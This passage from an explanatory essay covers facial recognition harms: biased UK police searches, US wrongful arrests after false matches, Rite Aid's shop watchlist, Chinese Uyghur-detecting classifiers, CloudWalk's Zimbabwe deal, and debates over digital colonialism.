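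Officers are still waiting for the new product, which the Home Office planned to try out in early 2026. In November it announced that forces could not start introducing it until 2027. Cognitec argues that later versions of its software are much less biased. The police use version 5.5, and the company had reached version 5.9 by the time the test came out, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The laboratory tested only the version the police had, so its results are not evidence for or against Cognitec's claim.

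### The proposed law

The inspectors complained that no single law governs retrospective searches, which makes it harder for forces to know when they may run one and what protection the public needs. A week before their report appeared, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) set out plans to change this with a legal code of practice and a new watchdog. The watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police would have to use independently tested products, with checks for bias by age, sex and race. A separate code would cover shops and other businesses.

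A duty to test for bias will help only if it covers the way police use the software. The Cognitec algorithm had no false positives for any group at a threshold of 0.90 but a large racial gap at 0.80, so a supplier could pass a test at 0.90 and a force could then run the software at 0.80. In 2024 the police chiefs already had the results of an independent test when they went back to a threshold they knew to be biased. The watchdog would need to know each force's threshold and test the software on images as poor as the ones investigators use.

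The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) reports that the government's public consultation, held between December 2025 and February 2026, found support for a specific law but disagreement about its contents. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on 17 November. He also asked who would decide whether a particular use was acceptable, how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). The government intends to put the changes in a Police Reform Bill, which it had not yet introduced in Parliament when Webster commented.

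## Wrongful arrests and shop alerts in the United States

American police have made wrongful arrests after false face matches since at least 2019. By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, knew of 15 people wrongly arrested this way, most of them Black. Shops have used the same kind of software to look for suspected thieves. At the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, the software sent thousands of false alerts, and staff followed, searched or threw out innocent customers.

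### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at home in front of his wife and two daughters. They accused him of stealing watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. They held him for thirty hours, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, and the county prosecutor later dismissed the case.

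The investigation relied on a blurry image of the thief. Detroit police search a state photo database that roughly 580 agencies can use, according to EFF, a digital rights group. A news report copied on techcom.pages.dev says the search covered driving licence photos as well as mugshots, and that the software returned Williams's licence photo. An American search can therefore lead police to someone they have never arrested, whereas the British database contains only photos of people the police have detained.

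Police then used a photo line-up, in which a witness looks for the culprit among pictures of the suspect and several other people. The security contractor who had supplied the footage identified Williams as the thief. If the contractor knew the thief only from that footage, the line-up merely repeated the comparison the software had made.

Even an eyewitness can easily pick the wrong person from such a line-up. The software has searched a huge number of faces for those most like the culprit's, while the other pictures show people who look less like the culprit. The witness will naturally pick the closest face. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that police had in effect used a computer to create "a rigged lineup".

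A magistrate still had to approve the arrest warrant. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving out important facts. It also alleged that Detroit had no policy on face searches at the time and had not trained officers on the risks.

Williams sued in 2021, and the two sides settled on 28 June 2024. The city paid him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reported. It also accepted new rules, which the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* and the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* describe:

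| Step | What went wrong | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Police used a blurry image | Examiners must tell detectives, courts and lawyers what makes a search less reliable |
| Line-up | Police had only the software's result to justify it | Police need independent, reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before they hold a line-up |
| Warrant and arrest | The detective allegedly left out important facts | Police may not arrest anyone based only on a search, or on a line-up that directly follows one |
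| Training | Officers allegedly had none on the risks | Officers must learn about the risks, including higher error rates for people of colour |

Detroit also agreed to an audit of every case since February 2017 in which police had used a face search to get an arrest warrant. The court can enforce the agreement for four years. Police may still start from a face search if they then do "old-fashioned police work", as Mayor put it in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*.

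The settlement did not require better software, so the same false matches can still occur, with the same racial gap. But they should lead to arrests less often.

### Porcha Woodruff and the cases reported in 2026

In February 2023, while Williams's lawsuit was still going on, Detroit police also wrongfully arrested Porcha Woodruff, a 32-year-old Black woman who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The carjacker had not been visibly pregnant. The police chief announced new policies that August, before the lawsuit was settled.

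Officers have overlooked other obvious differences. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU report that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the police wanted.

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. According to the lawsuit he filed in June 2026, facial recognition software rated him "a 93% match" to poor surveillance pictures. That score does not mean there was a 93% chance that he was the man in the pictures.

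A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the police did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a "regular", that Dillon lived five hours away, or that number plate cameras had not recorded his car near the restaurant. Prosecutors dropped the charges within weeks.

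The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs Florida's face search system, denied failing to train officers. It told ABC News (*Man sues law enforcement*, 2026) that "facial recognition results are never 'matches'" and that any officer who made an arrest based solely on such a result was to blame. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) no longer names the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

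Dillon was not the only person wrongly arrested in the area. The Jacksonville sheriff's office had a North Carolina man jailed for three months after a false match, and he lost his job, his home and custody of his children. Payne (September 2026) concluded in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that the justice system had failed an innocent person in a Jacksonville case "at nearly every step of the process".

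Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent almost six months in jail accused of bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. She went free on Christmas Eve after her lawyer produced bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog.

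Lipps is suing the city and a detective for $10 million. She alleges that the probe image came from the fraudster's fake identity card, not the bank's cameras. If so, even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card, not who carried it into the bank. She also alleges that Fargo police had no policy on face searches. The police deny wrongdoing, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026).

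Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a policy of treating a face match only as a lead. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a forged cheque at a bank there, and Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a picture from the bank's camera through face matching software. *Federal judge rules detective can be sued for jailing man* (Uniting Now, 2026) reports that the software returned two different men. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. He argues in his lawsuit that he and the suspect had little in common except being Black men with facial hair. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

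On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he ruled that the US constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they have broken clearly established law. The judge saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has yet to decide whether Osorio's account is true.

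### The known cases and the missing ones

The ACLU's count of 15 is probably too low, even for publicly reported cases. Its list of states does not include Kentucky, so it leaves out Osorio, whose case would bring the total to 16. An earlier ACLU list also omitted Jason Vernau, whom the AI Incident Database names among the people harmed by false matches. The Federation of American Scientists counted only nine documented cases as of March 2026.

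Most of the people in the known cases are Black, including all three in Detroit. Fortune (2023) reported that at least five Black people had sued over such arrests. More white people have since come forward, including Dillon, whom Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes as white, and Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland.

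These cases are a poor sample of all wrongful arrests because many defendants never learn that police used the software. According to the AI Incident Database, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, Miami police told fewer than 7% of defendants about it. To be counted among these cases, people also need a way to prove their innocence. Osorio, Lipps, Dillon and Kimberlee Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crimes they were accused of. Someone who lived near the crime scene and had spent the day alone would find it much harder to get the charges dropped, and might plead guilty.

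Nobody can calculate an error rate or a reliable racial breakdown from these cases. Cases may also be more likely to become public if they resemble ones that lawyers and journalists already know about.

### Four possible causes of a racial gap

If false matches do lead to wrongful arrests of Black people more often than of white people, the algorithm is one possible cause. Many products gave more false positives for Black people in NIST's tests, and a more accurate product could reduce that gap.

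The gallery of photos that police search can produce a racial gap in false matches even if the algorithm is equally accurate for everyone. Black people are over-represented in American mugshot databases, according to Black Enterprise's *New Research Proves Facial Recognition Technology Targets Black People*. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and white residents, but its gallery contains 60,000 Black people and 20,000 white people. Suppose the software also has a one in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching a suspect with each stranger of the same race, and never confuses people of different races. A hundred searches for Black suspects would then produce about 60 false matches, and a hundred searches for white suspects about 20. Police could narrow this gap by deleting the mugshots of people who were never convicted, if those people are disproportionately Black. Searching driving licence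 photos would also make the gallery more representative, but it would expose almost every driver to the risk of a false match.

The choice of whom to search for can also produce a gap, as the National Physical Laboratory warned about British searches.

The last possible cause is what officers do with a match. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites the Washington Post's finding that officers routinely ignore the rules and arrest the most likely match without investigating first. This harms people of every race, as Dillon's case shows. If officers were quicker to believe a match when the suspect was Black, it would also widen the racial gap. A list of wrongful arrests can't show whether they are, because it leaves out the matches officers rejected.

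To separate the four causes, researchers would need records of every search, including who was in the probe image, whose faces the software returned and what officers did next. Detroit's audit covers only cases in which police got a warrant, so it can't provide all of these records.

### Arrests in 1,136 cities

Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, combined government data on policing, arrests and population for 1,136 American cities in 2016. They found that cities whose police used face recognition had higher arrest rates for Black people and lower ones for white people than cities whose police did not. The effect was larger for adults.

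Cities that buy such software may differ from other cities in many ways, so Johnson and colleagues used a "doubly robust" method. It estimates from each city's other characteristics how likely its police were to have the software, and uses this estimate to make the two groups of cities more comparable. It also predicts arrest rates from the same characteristics. The result should hold if either model is right, provided the data include every important difference between the cities.

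That condition is hard to meet because a police department that buys face recognition early may also patrol more aggressively or buy other surveillance tools, which could raise Black arrest rates even if officers never ran a face search. With data from only one year, the study can't show whether arrests changed after a department got the software. False matches also don't easily explain the fall in white arrests, since they can only add innocent suspects. Officers may have shifted their attention from white suspects to Black ones, but the study does not trace individual searches.

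In the Scientific American article *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can’t Tell Black People Apart*, two of the researchers, Johnson and Johnson (2023), blame a lack of Black faces in training data, officers' belief that the software is infallible, and officers' own biases. All three explanations are plausible, but the comparison of cities does not test them. Black Enterprise claimed in its headline that the research proved a rise in false arrests, but the study counted all arrests, whether or not the person was guilty.

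### Rite Aid's watchlist

Rite Aid used face matching in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company. Its complaint, FTC (2023), describes a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people whom Rite Aid suspected of crimes, mostly in its shops. The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and many of the pictures on the watchlist were blurred or badly lit.

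Software compared camera images of each customer with the watchlist. If the similarity score passed a threshold, the software sent an alert to employees' phones containing the two pictures and an instruction, but usually not the score. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

The alerts were often implausible. A single watchlist picture produced more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops across the country. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another picture that produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Employees in another shop called the police on a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

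The complaint contains evidence on two possible causes of a racial gap. One is where Rite Aid put the cameras. About 80% of its shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face matching were in other areas. These figures imply that a shop in those other areas was about six times as likely to have the cameras (60 ÷ 20, compared with 40 ÷ 80). This placement would have subjected Black, Asian and Latino customers to more surveillance even if the software had been perfectly accurate.

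The other cause is the software. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in mainly white areas. They were also more likely to have low scores when the person on the watchlist had a typically female name. Low-scoring alerts were more often wrong, so the FTC concluded that women and Black, Asian and Latino customers were especially likely to be harmed.

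The FTC could not give a false alert rate for each group because Rite Aid had not kept the records needed. Employees did not record an outcome for about two thirds of alerts between December 2019 and July 2020. The company had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, and an internal presentation on expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

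Employees also went beyond their instructions. When an alert called for observing someone or offering customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Police have similarly treated matches as more than the leads they were supposed to be.

Rite Aid settled the case without a trial, so no court tested these allegations. The settlement, which a judge approved on 26 February 2024, bans the company from using face recognition or facial analysis for security or surveillance for five years. According to an FTC summary for businesses, Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. If the company later uses another automated biometric security system, it must test the system, notify people it adds to a watchlist and stop using the system if errors put customers at risk.

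### Leads, convictions and bans

Police value face searches because they can suggest a name when investigators have only a picture. Miami police ran about 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, or about one arrest for every 13 searches and one conviction for every 50. Some of those offenders might have escaped without the software, but the totals do not show how many. Johnson and Johnson criticise the technology but also see value in automating slow work and a potential to improve public safety.

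In a court brief, the NACDL (2026), an association of American defence lawyers, cites a 2020 news story whose headline reported that Detroit's police chief put the software's misidentification rate at 96%. A tool that is usually wrong can still give detectives useful leads if checking each one is quick and harmless, but arresting someone is neither quick nor harmless.

More than 20 cities and other jurisdictions, including Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco, have banned police from using face recognition. EFF supports bans even if the software becomes fully accurate, because it considers the technology too dangerous for police to have. A ban prevents false matches in a city's own searches, but it also prevents correct ones.

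The alternative is to allow searches but treat a match only as a lead. Florence had such a rule, but Osorio was still jailed. Detroit's rule is stricter because it also limits what police may do next, and a court can enforce it. Indiana has enacted a similar protection, and a New Jersey legislative committee has approved a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. These stricter rules address the failure that recurs in the known cases, while still letting police use leads that prove sound.

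Local rules of either kind have a gap, because a match can come from someone they don't cover. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and replied with her name, which the investigator passed to the Maryland police. A rule that covered only the police's own searches would not have protected her. Judge Meredith's reasoning would have, because it concerns the evidence for an arrest, whoever ran the search, but other courts do not have to follow it.

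## Ethnic classifiers in China, face data from Zimbabwe and the argument from colonialism

A more accurate face search would lead police to fewer innocent people, but some software does more harm as its accuracy improves. Several Chinese companies have built classifiers that pick out the faces of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in north-western China. The better such a program works, the more Uyghurs it exposes to the police. One of these companies, CloudWalk, signed an agreement with Zimbabwe in 2018 and expected to receive images of Zimbabweans' faces, which could help its software recognise darker-skinned people. Critics call both cases colonial, though they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

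### The "Uyghur alarm"

The US Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* (December 2021) gives estimates that Xinjiang's authorities had arbitrarily detained between 1 million and 1.8 million Uyghurs and members of other minorities since 2017. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) describes a decade of repression that amounts to crimes against humanity.

In January 2018, early in this campaign, the electronics company Huawei finished testing face software from Megvii, the maker of Face++. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform. Its report listed a "Uyghur alert" among the "basic functions" that Megvii's software had passed. The report was marked confidential, but anyone could find it on Huawei's website through Google, according to *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020) by IPVM, an American research company that covers video surveillance.

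Huawei deleted the file after IPVM asked about it. The company said the report was "simply a test" that had not been used in the real world, and later added that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups, but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story "purely slander". The French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei over the story.

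The document proves that the alarm was tested successfully, but not that any police force used it. Still, Huawei's claim to supply only general-purpose products is hard to reconcile with a patent application that it and the Chinese Academy of Sciences filed in July 2018. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, reports that the application described a system for classifying passers-by as either Han (China's ethnic majority) or Uyghur.

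Healy, who worked for IPVM, wrote this report for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London. He explains that a company has to build such a classifier deliberately, because face matching does not produce one as a side effect. The company has to collect thousands of pictures of Uyghurs and pay people to label them, which probably takes thousands of hours.

The police created the demand for these classifiers. In 2017 China's Ministry of Public Security drafted a standard that called for software to sort faces into "Uyghur/Non-Uyghur". The ministry never published it, but IPVM found 12 later government projects that required the feature, from Beijing to the south-eastern province of Fujian. Healy lists several products that offered it. Dahua, a camera maker, advertised "real-time Uyghur warnings" to police. Alibaba's software for moderating online content could check whether a face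 in a video was Uyghur. Tiandy, another camera company, offered four "race" labels: "yellow", "black", "white" and "the Uyghurs".

Much of this evidence comes from one organisation, IPVM, which openly campaigns against such products. But IPVM took most of it from the companies' own manuals, patents and websites, and from government tenders.

### Why accuracy makes the harm worse

The 2017 draft asked for an accuracy of only 70%. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a city's cameras, that 100 of them are Uyghurs, and that the classifier is equally accurate for Uyghurs and for everyone else:

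| Accuracy | Uyghurs flagged | Uyghurs missed | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 29,970 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 999 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At 70% accuracy, the police would have to check about 430 people for every Uyghur they found, so they would probably ignore most alarms. At 99.9%, half the alarms would be correct, and officers could follow up every one. Almost 30,000 other people would avoid a mistaken check, but the program would also flag the 30 Uyghurs whom the less accurate one missed.

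The darker-skinned women whom the classifiers in Gender Shades mislabelled stood to gain from more accurate ones. But a developer can't make a Uyghur alarm better for Uyghurs by adding more pictures of them to the training data. An inaccurate alarm can harm them too, since an officer can use it as an excuse to stop someone.

Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school said that an ethnic classifier has "no positive application", according to ID Tech Wire's *Huawei, Megvii Designed Facial Recognition System to Target Uighur Minorities*. That goes slightly too far, because auditors use ethnic labels to compare error rates between groups. But they can do this with a fixed set of photographs, without an alarm connected to street cameras.

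### Student photographs and retracted papers

In *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2018), university researchers Wang, Zhang and colleagues used well-lit, front-facing photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University in China, 100 each from the Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean minorities. They could identify a student's ethnicity with 78% accuracy from the most useful part of the face, an area including the eyes, nose and mouth, according to IPVM's *PRC Minority Ethnicity Recognition Research Targeted Uyghurs, Breached Ethical Standards*. The researchers suggested that their work might help anthropologists. Reuters reporter Needham notes that the Chinese government funded it and that the paper also mentioned border control and public security as uses for face recognition.

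Os Keyes, who had studied gender classifiers, drew attention to the paper on Twitter in May 2019. Its publisher, Wiley, defended it with an argument that sounds like the lesson of Gender Shades, saying that research on face recognition "is enriched by expanding beyond white, Caucasian subjects". IPVM pointed out that the paper was about recognising ethnicity, not about making face recognition work for more people.

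Curtin University in Australia, where one of the researchers worked, found in 2021 that he had not obtained informed consent or the required ethics approval. The students' consent form did not mention that the study would try to identify ethnicities. Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper. Wiley instead published a note, also called *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (2022), in which it removed Curtin's name and explained that Dalian Minzu University had approved the study.

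Wiley's *Expression of Concern* (2020) had already warned readers about the dates. The researchers said they collected the data in 2014, but pictures from the same set seemed to have appeared in a 2010 article. Wiley added evidence in its *Correction to "Expression of Concern"* (2024) but still had not retracted the paper.

Another publisher, the engineering association IEEE, did retract a study that used the same faces, because the database no longer existed and the researchers had not answered IEEE's questions about consent. In 2021, two Springer Nature journals withdrew papers based on Uyghurs' DNA, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Retraction of XPCC Study by Prominent Medical Journal*.

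The dispute over the face studies was about consent, approval and records, not the research's purpose. A study with signed forms and accurate dates could meet such rules and still help the police find Uyghurs. It is also doubtful whether Uyghur students could freely refuse a request from a state university while the government was detaining Uyghurs in huge numbers. Even after a paper is retracted, companies can still use its method.

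### Evidence since 2022

Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, said in July 2022 that it had stopped fitting cameras with software to recognise minorities. That December, a county on the southern island of Hainan awarded a $6 million contract that specified Hikvision technology with Uyghur detection, according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023). In October 2023, a Hikvision software guide still listed the question "are they an ethnic minority", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*. Hikvision deleted the guide when IPVM asked about it.

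The next month IPVM asked Hikvision about a university project that included alerts about "ethnic minority students" during the "fasting month". Hikvision replied in a letter to its partners, *IMPORTANT* (2023), that it and the university had left the feature out after considering human rights. It also denied that any of its products recognised ethnicity.

More recently, Mishel Kondi of the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, an American research group, examined more than 340,000 procurement records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, some from as late as January 2026. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) quotes one of the terms Kondi found, "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm". Procurement records show what officials wanted to buy, but not how well it worked.

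Police in China can also find Uyghurs without an ethnic classifier by using ordinary face matching against the identity database, because Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity. A company could therefore truthfully say it had removed its Uyghur label while police continued to find Uyghurs. Faces are also only one of many sources of data. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, reports that officials in Xinjiang often scored people out of 100 and took points off for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55 or simply being Uyghur. Xinjiang's government told Kang that it does not target any ethnicity and uses the technology against terrorism and crime.

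### CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe

CloudWalk's software could warn the authorities if too many Uyghurs or Tibetans gathered in one place, according to the US Treasury. In April 2018 the company told the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, that it had signed a "strategic cooperation framework agreement" with Zimbabwe for a mass face recognition project. RADII's *China Exports Facial Scan Tech to Zimbabwe* reports that the system would serve banks and "intelligent security". Research ICT Africa's *Zimbabwe's Vision 2030 clouds Big Brother technology* (2021) reports that the plans also included airports, railway stations and a national face database.

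Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* reported that Zimbabwe would share a database of millions of faces as part of the deal. Yao Zhiqiang of CloudWalk said that software for black faces had to treat colour, bones and features differently from software for Asian faces, and that developing it required enough data. CloudWalk had a real technical problem to solve, since NIST's tests found high false positive rates for people from East and West Africa.

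The public knows much less about what happened next. The *Digest* (2018) of MISA Zimbabwe, a group that defends media freedom, called the details of Zimbabwe's new agreements with China "sketchy" and relied on the Global Times for its account of this one. In May 2018 CloudWalk was training its software on data it had collected itself while it waited for Zimbabwe's database, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. The project also depended on new cameras and networks, and an upcoming election had slowed it down.

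Later accounts disagree about whether CloudWalk got the faces:

- In 2021 the US Treasury stated that the agreement required Zimbabwe to send pictures from its surveillance network to CloudWalk's offices in China, but gave no source.
- In June 2022 the headline of Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean's face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* announced that the company had the faces, while the article described it as "getting nearer" to a database of all registered voters.
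- Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe is building a Big Brother surveillance state* (2023) claimed that CloudWalk was already harvesting the data of millions of people from voter registration.

None of these accounts documents a transfer with a contract, a delivery record or a statement from Zimbabwe's electoral commission. CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025) cites an online entry that describes CloudWalk's technology as deployed in Zimbabwe, but installing cameras there does not show that face data was sent abroad. The safest conclusion is that CloudWalk wanted the data and expected to get it, but nobody has publicly shown whether it did.

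Voter photographs would also have been less useful than the headlines implied. A voter roll usually holds only one picture of each person. Such a roll would help CloudWalk measure how often its software confused two Zimbabweans, but training the software would require more pictures of the same people, such as the surveillance images the Treasury mentioned.

Opposition parties had pressed for electoral reform, according to Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China's AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020). But even an unfinished system could worry voters. The Engine Room's *Digital ID in Zimbabwe* reports that ruling party members convinced some people that biometric registration could reveal how they would vote. A more accurate system would mistake fewer Zimbabweans for criminals, but it would also help the government find its opponents.

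### Fingerprints in Bengal

Colonial officials had earlier tested a method of identification on subjects who were in no position to object. In 1858 William Herschel, a British administrator in Bengal, had a road contractor named Rajyadhar Konai press his inked hand onto the back of a contract. Herschel later wrote that he wanted to frighten Konai out of denying his signature. By 1877 he was taking fingerprints from pensioners, prisoners and people registering deeds. Chandak Sengoopta recounts this history in *Imprint of the Raj* (2003).

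Fingerprints were of little use for identifying an unknown person until clerks could search a large file of them. In the 1890s Azizul Haque and Hem Chandra Bose, two Indian officers in the Bengal police, developed much of a system for doing this. It sorted sets of prints into 1,024 (2¹⁰) groups according to which of the ten fingers had a whorl, a pattern of circles or spirals, so a clerk had to search only one group. Their superior, Edward Henry, published the system under his own name and took it to London's police in 1901.

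Critics see several features of this history in modern systems. British officials distrusted Indians' word and tested fingerprinting on people they ruled before bringing it to Britain. Henry got most of the credit for his officers' work. But a technique's colonial origin does not determine what it does today. The eugenicist Francis Galton looked for racial differences in fingerprints and was disappointed to find none that he could use. Fingerprinting can identify a person without assigning them to a race, but the only function of a Uyghur classifier is to sort people by ethnicity.

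### Three theories of digital colonialism

In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac distinguish colonialism, which is rule over a territory, from "coloniality", the relations of power that survive after that rule ends. Mohamed and Isaac worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Png was at the University of Oxford. They sort the harms of AI into three kinds, which can be applied to both cases:

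| Kind of harm | Meaning | Uyghur classifiers | CloudWalk in Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic oppression | Automated systems keep one group below another | Police receive alarms about people because of their ethnicity | The government could use the cameras to follow its opponents |
| Algorithmic exploitation | Companies or institutions take unfair advantage of people, for instance by testing products on them | Researchers photographed students without explaining the purpose | Citizens' faces would improve a foreign company's product |
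| Algorithmic dispossession | Power, assets or rights pass from many people to a few | Uyghurs lose freedom of movement and control over their data | Citizens lose control of their data to their government and a company abroad |

The Uyghur classifiers are mainly a case of oppression, and the Zimbabwean agreement, as reported, is mainly one of exploitation and dispossession. Mohamed, Png and Isaac's own example of exploitative testing is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its tools in Nigerian and Kenyan elections, intending to use them in Britain and the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Exporting Repression* similarly argues that China uses developing countries as "laboratories" for surveillance technology.

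Abeba Birhane, who also worked on the studies of offensive labels, puts more emphasis on dependence. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), she argues that technology companies now gain the kind of control that colonial powers took by force, and do so by offering to solve social problems. Africans import software that reflects other people's priorities, and local alternatives struggle to develop. She is mainly concerned with Western companies, but her argument also applies to CloudWalk. If a single foreign supplier ran the software in Zimbabwe's banks, airports and police stations, the country would find it hard to switch, and the supplier would own the improvements made with citizens' faces. The argument applies less well to Xinjiang, because the Chinese state has many domestic suppliers.

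Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue in *The Costs of Connection* (2019) that "data colonialism" takes human life as its resource, where historical colonialism took land, labour and minerals. It turns what people do, say and look like into data that companies can profit from. Quartz drew the same comparison in 2018, suggesting that Africa might again be handing over natural resources for too little in return. Companies also profit in Xinjiang, where Dahua won almost $1 billion in contracts, according to Healy, but the police there want the data mainly to control people.

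### Has the word lost its meaning?

Couldry and Mejias apply their theory to all users of digital services, in rich countries as well as poor ones. One objection is that if a Californian scrolling through Instagram is colonised, the word no longer distinguishes her from a Uyghur in a camp. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang had raised a related worry in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012). They argue that decolonisation means returning land and life to Indigenous people, and that using the word for other reforms lets settlers feel better without giving anything back.

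Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing colonialism's seizure of resources on a scale that made a new economy possible, not its violence. Karen Hao makes a similar concession in *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI and its rivals. She compares these companies to empires because they take other people's work and data and rely on cheap labour, but accepts that they do not use the open violence of past empires.

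This reply keeps the comparison coherent but leaves out much of what made colonialism terrible. The word "colonialism" is most useful when it captures something that "exploitation" or "lack of consent" would miss, such as a category that outsiders imposed or a benefit to a foreign power. Companies have also gathered darker-skinned people's faces on poor terms inside the United States, so the border between two countries cannot fully explain the practice.

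### Zimbabwe's own choices

The theory can also make African governments look like passive victims. According to Research ICT Africa, Zimbabwe's former ambassadors to China and an adviser to President Emmerson Mnangagwa celebrated the partnership with CloudWalk. Yao said Zimbabwe had come to China looking for a whole package of infrastructure and technology. A Zimbabwean consultant told the Global Times that he had watched "with envy" as Chinese people paid for meals with their faces. Iginio Gagliardone's *China, Africa, and the Future of the Internet* (2019) found that governments such as Ethiopia's used Chinese money and equipment to pursue their own plans.

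One reply is that colonial powers often ruled through local leaders, so a government's agreement doesn't prove that its citizens agreed. Birhane's essay also covers start-ups in Addis Ababa, Lagos and Nairobi, whose founders come from both inside and outside the continent. But treating every willing government as a colonial go-between would make the theory impossible to refute. It would also understate the responsibility of Mnangagwa's government, which had its own reasons to want cameras. It would be fairer to judge the deal by its terms, including whether citizens could see the contract or refuse to take part, and what the country received for its data. The agreement did badly on at least the first of these.

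### China as a colonial power

Xinjiang fits poorly with many critiques of digital colonialism, which treat Western companies as the colonisers. There, a state governs a people inside its own borders, which some scholars call colonial in the older, territorial sense. Millward and Peterson (2020) write that Communist Party policies have increased "colonial development" in Xinjiang and eroded Uyghur autonomy by force. Tatlow and Feng describe the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that holds about 15% of the region's land and runs its own cities. A 2014 Chinese government white paper traced the Corps to an ancient practice of stationing troops to farm and guard the frontier.

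The labelling of photographs may also have followed this pattern. Healy found advertisements for jobs labelling pictures and video at a "Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute" in a paramilitary police camp. Applicants had to be Han. Hikvision deleted the advertisements and denied that the institute existed, and it is unclear what the pictures were for.

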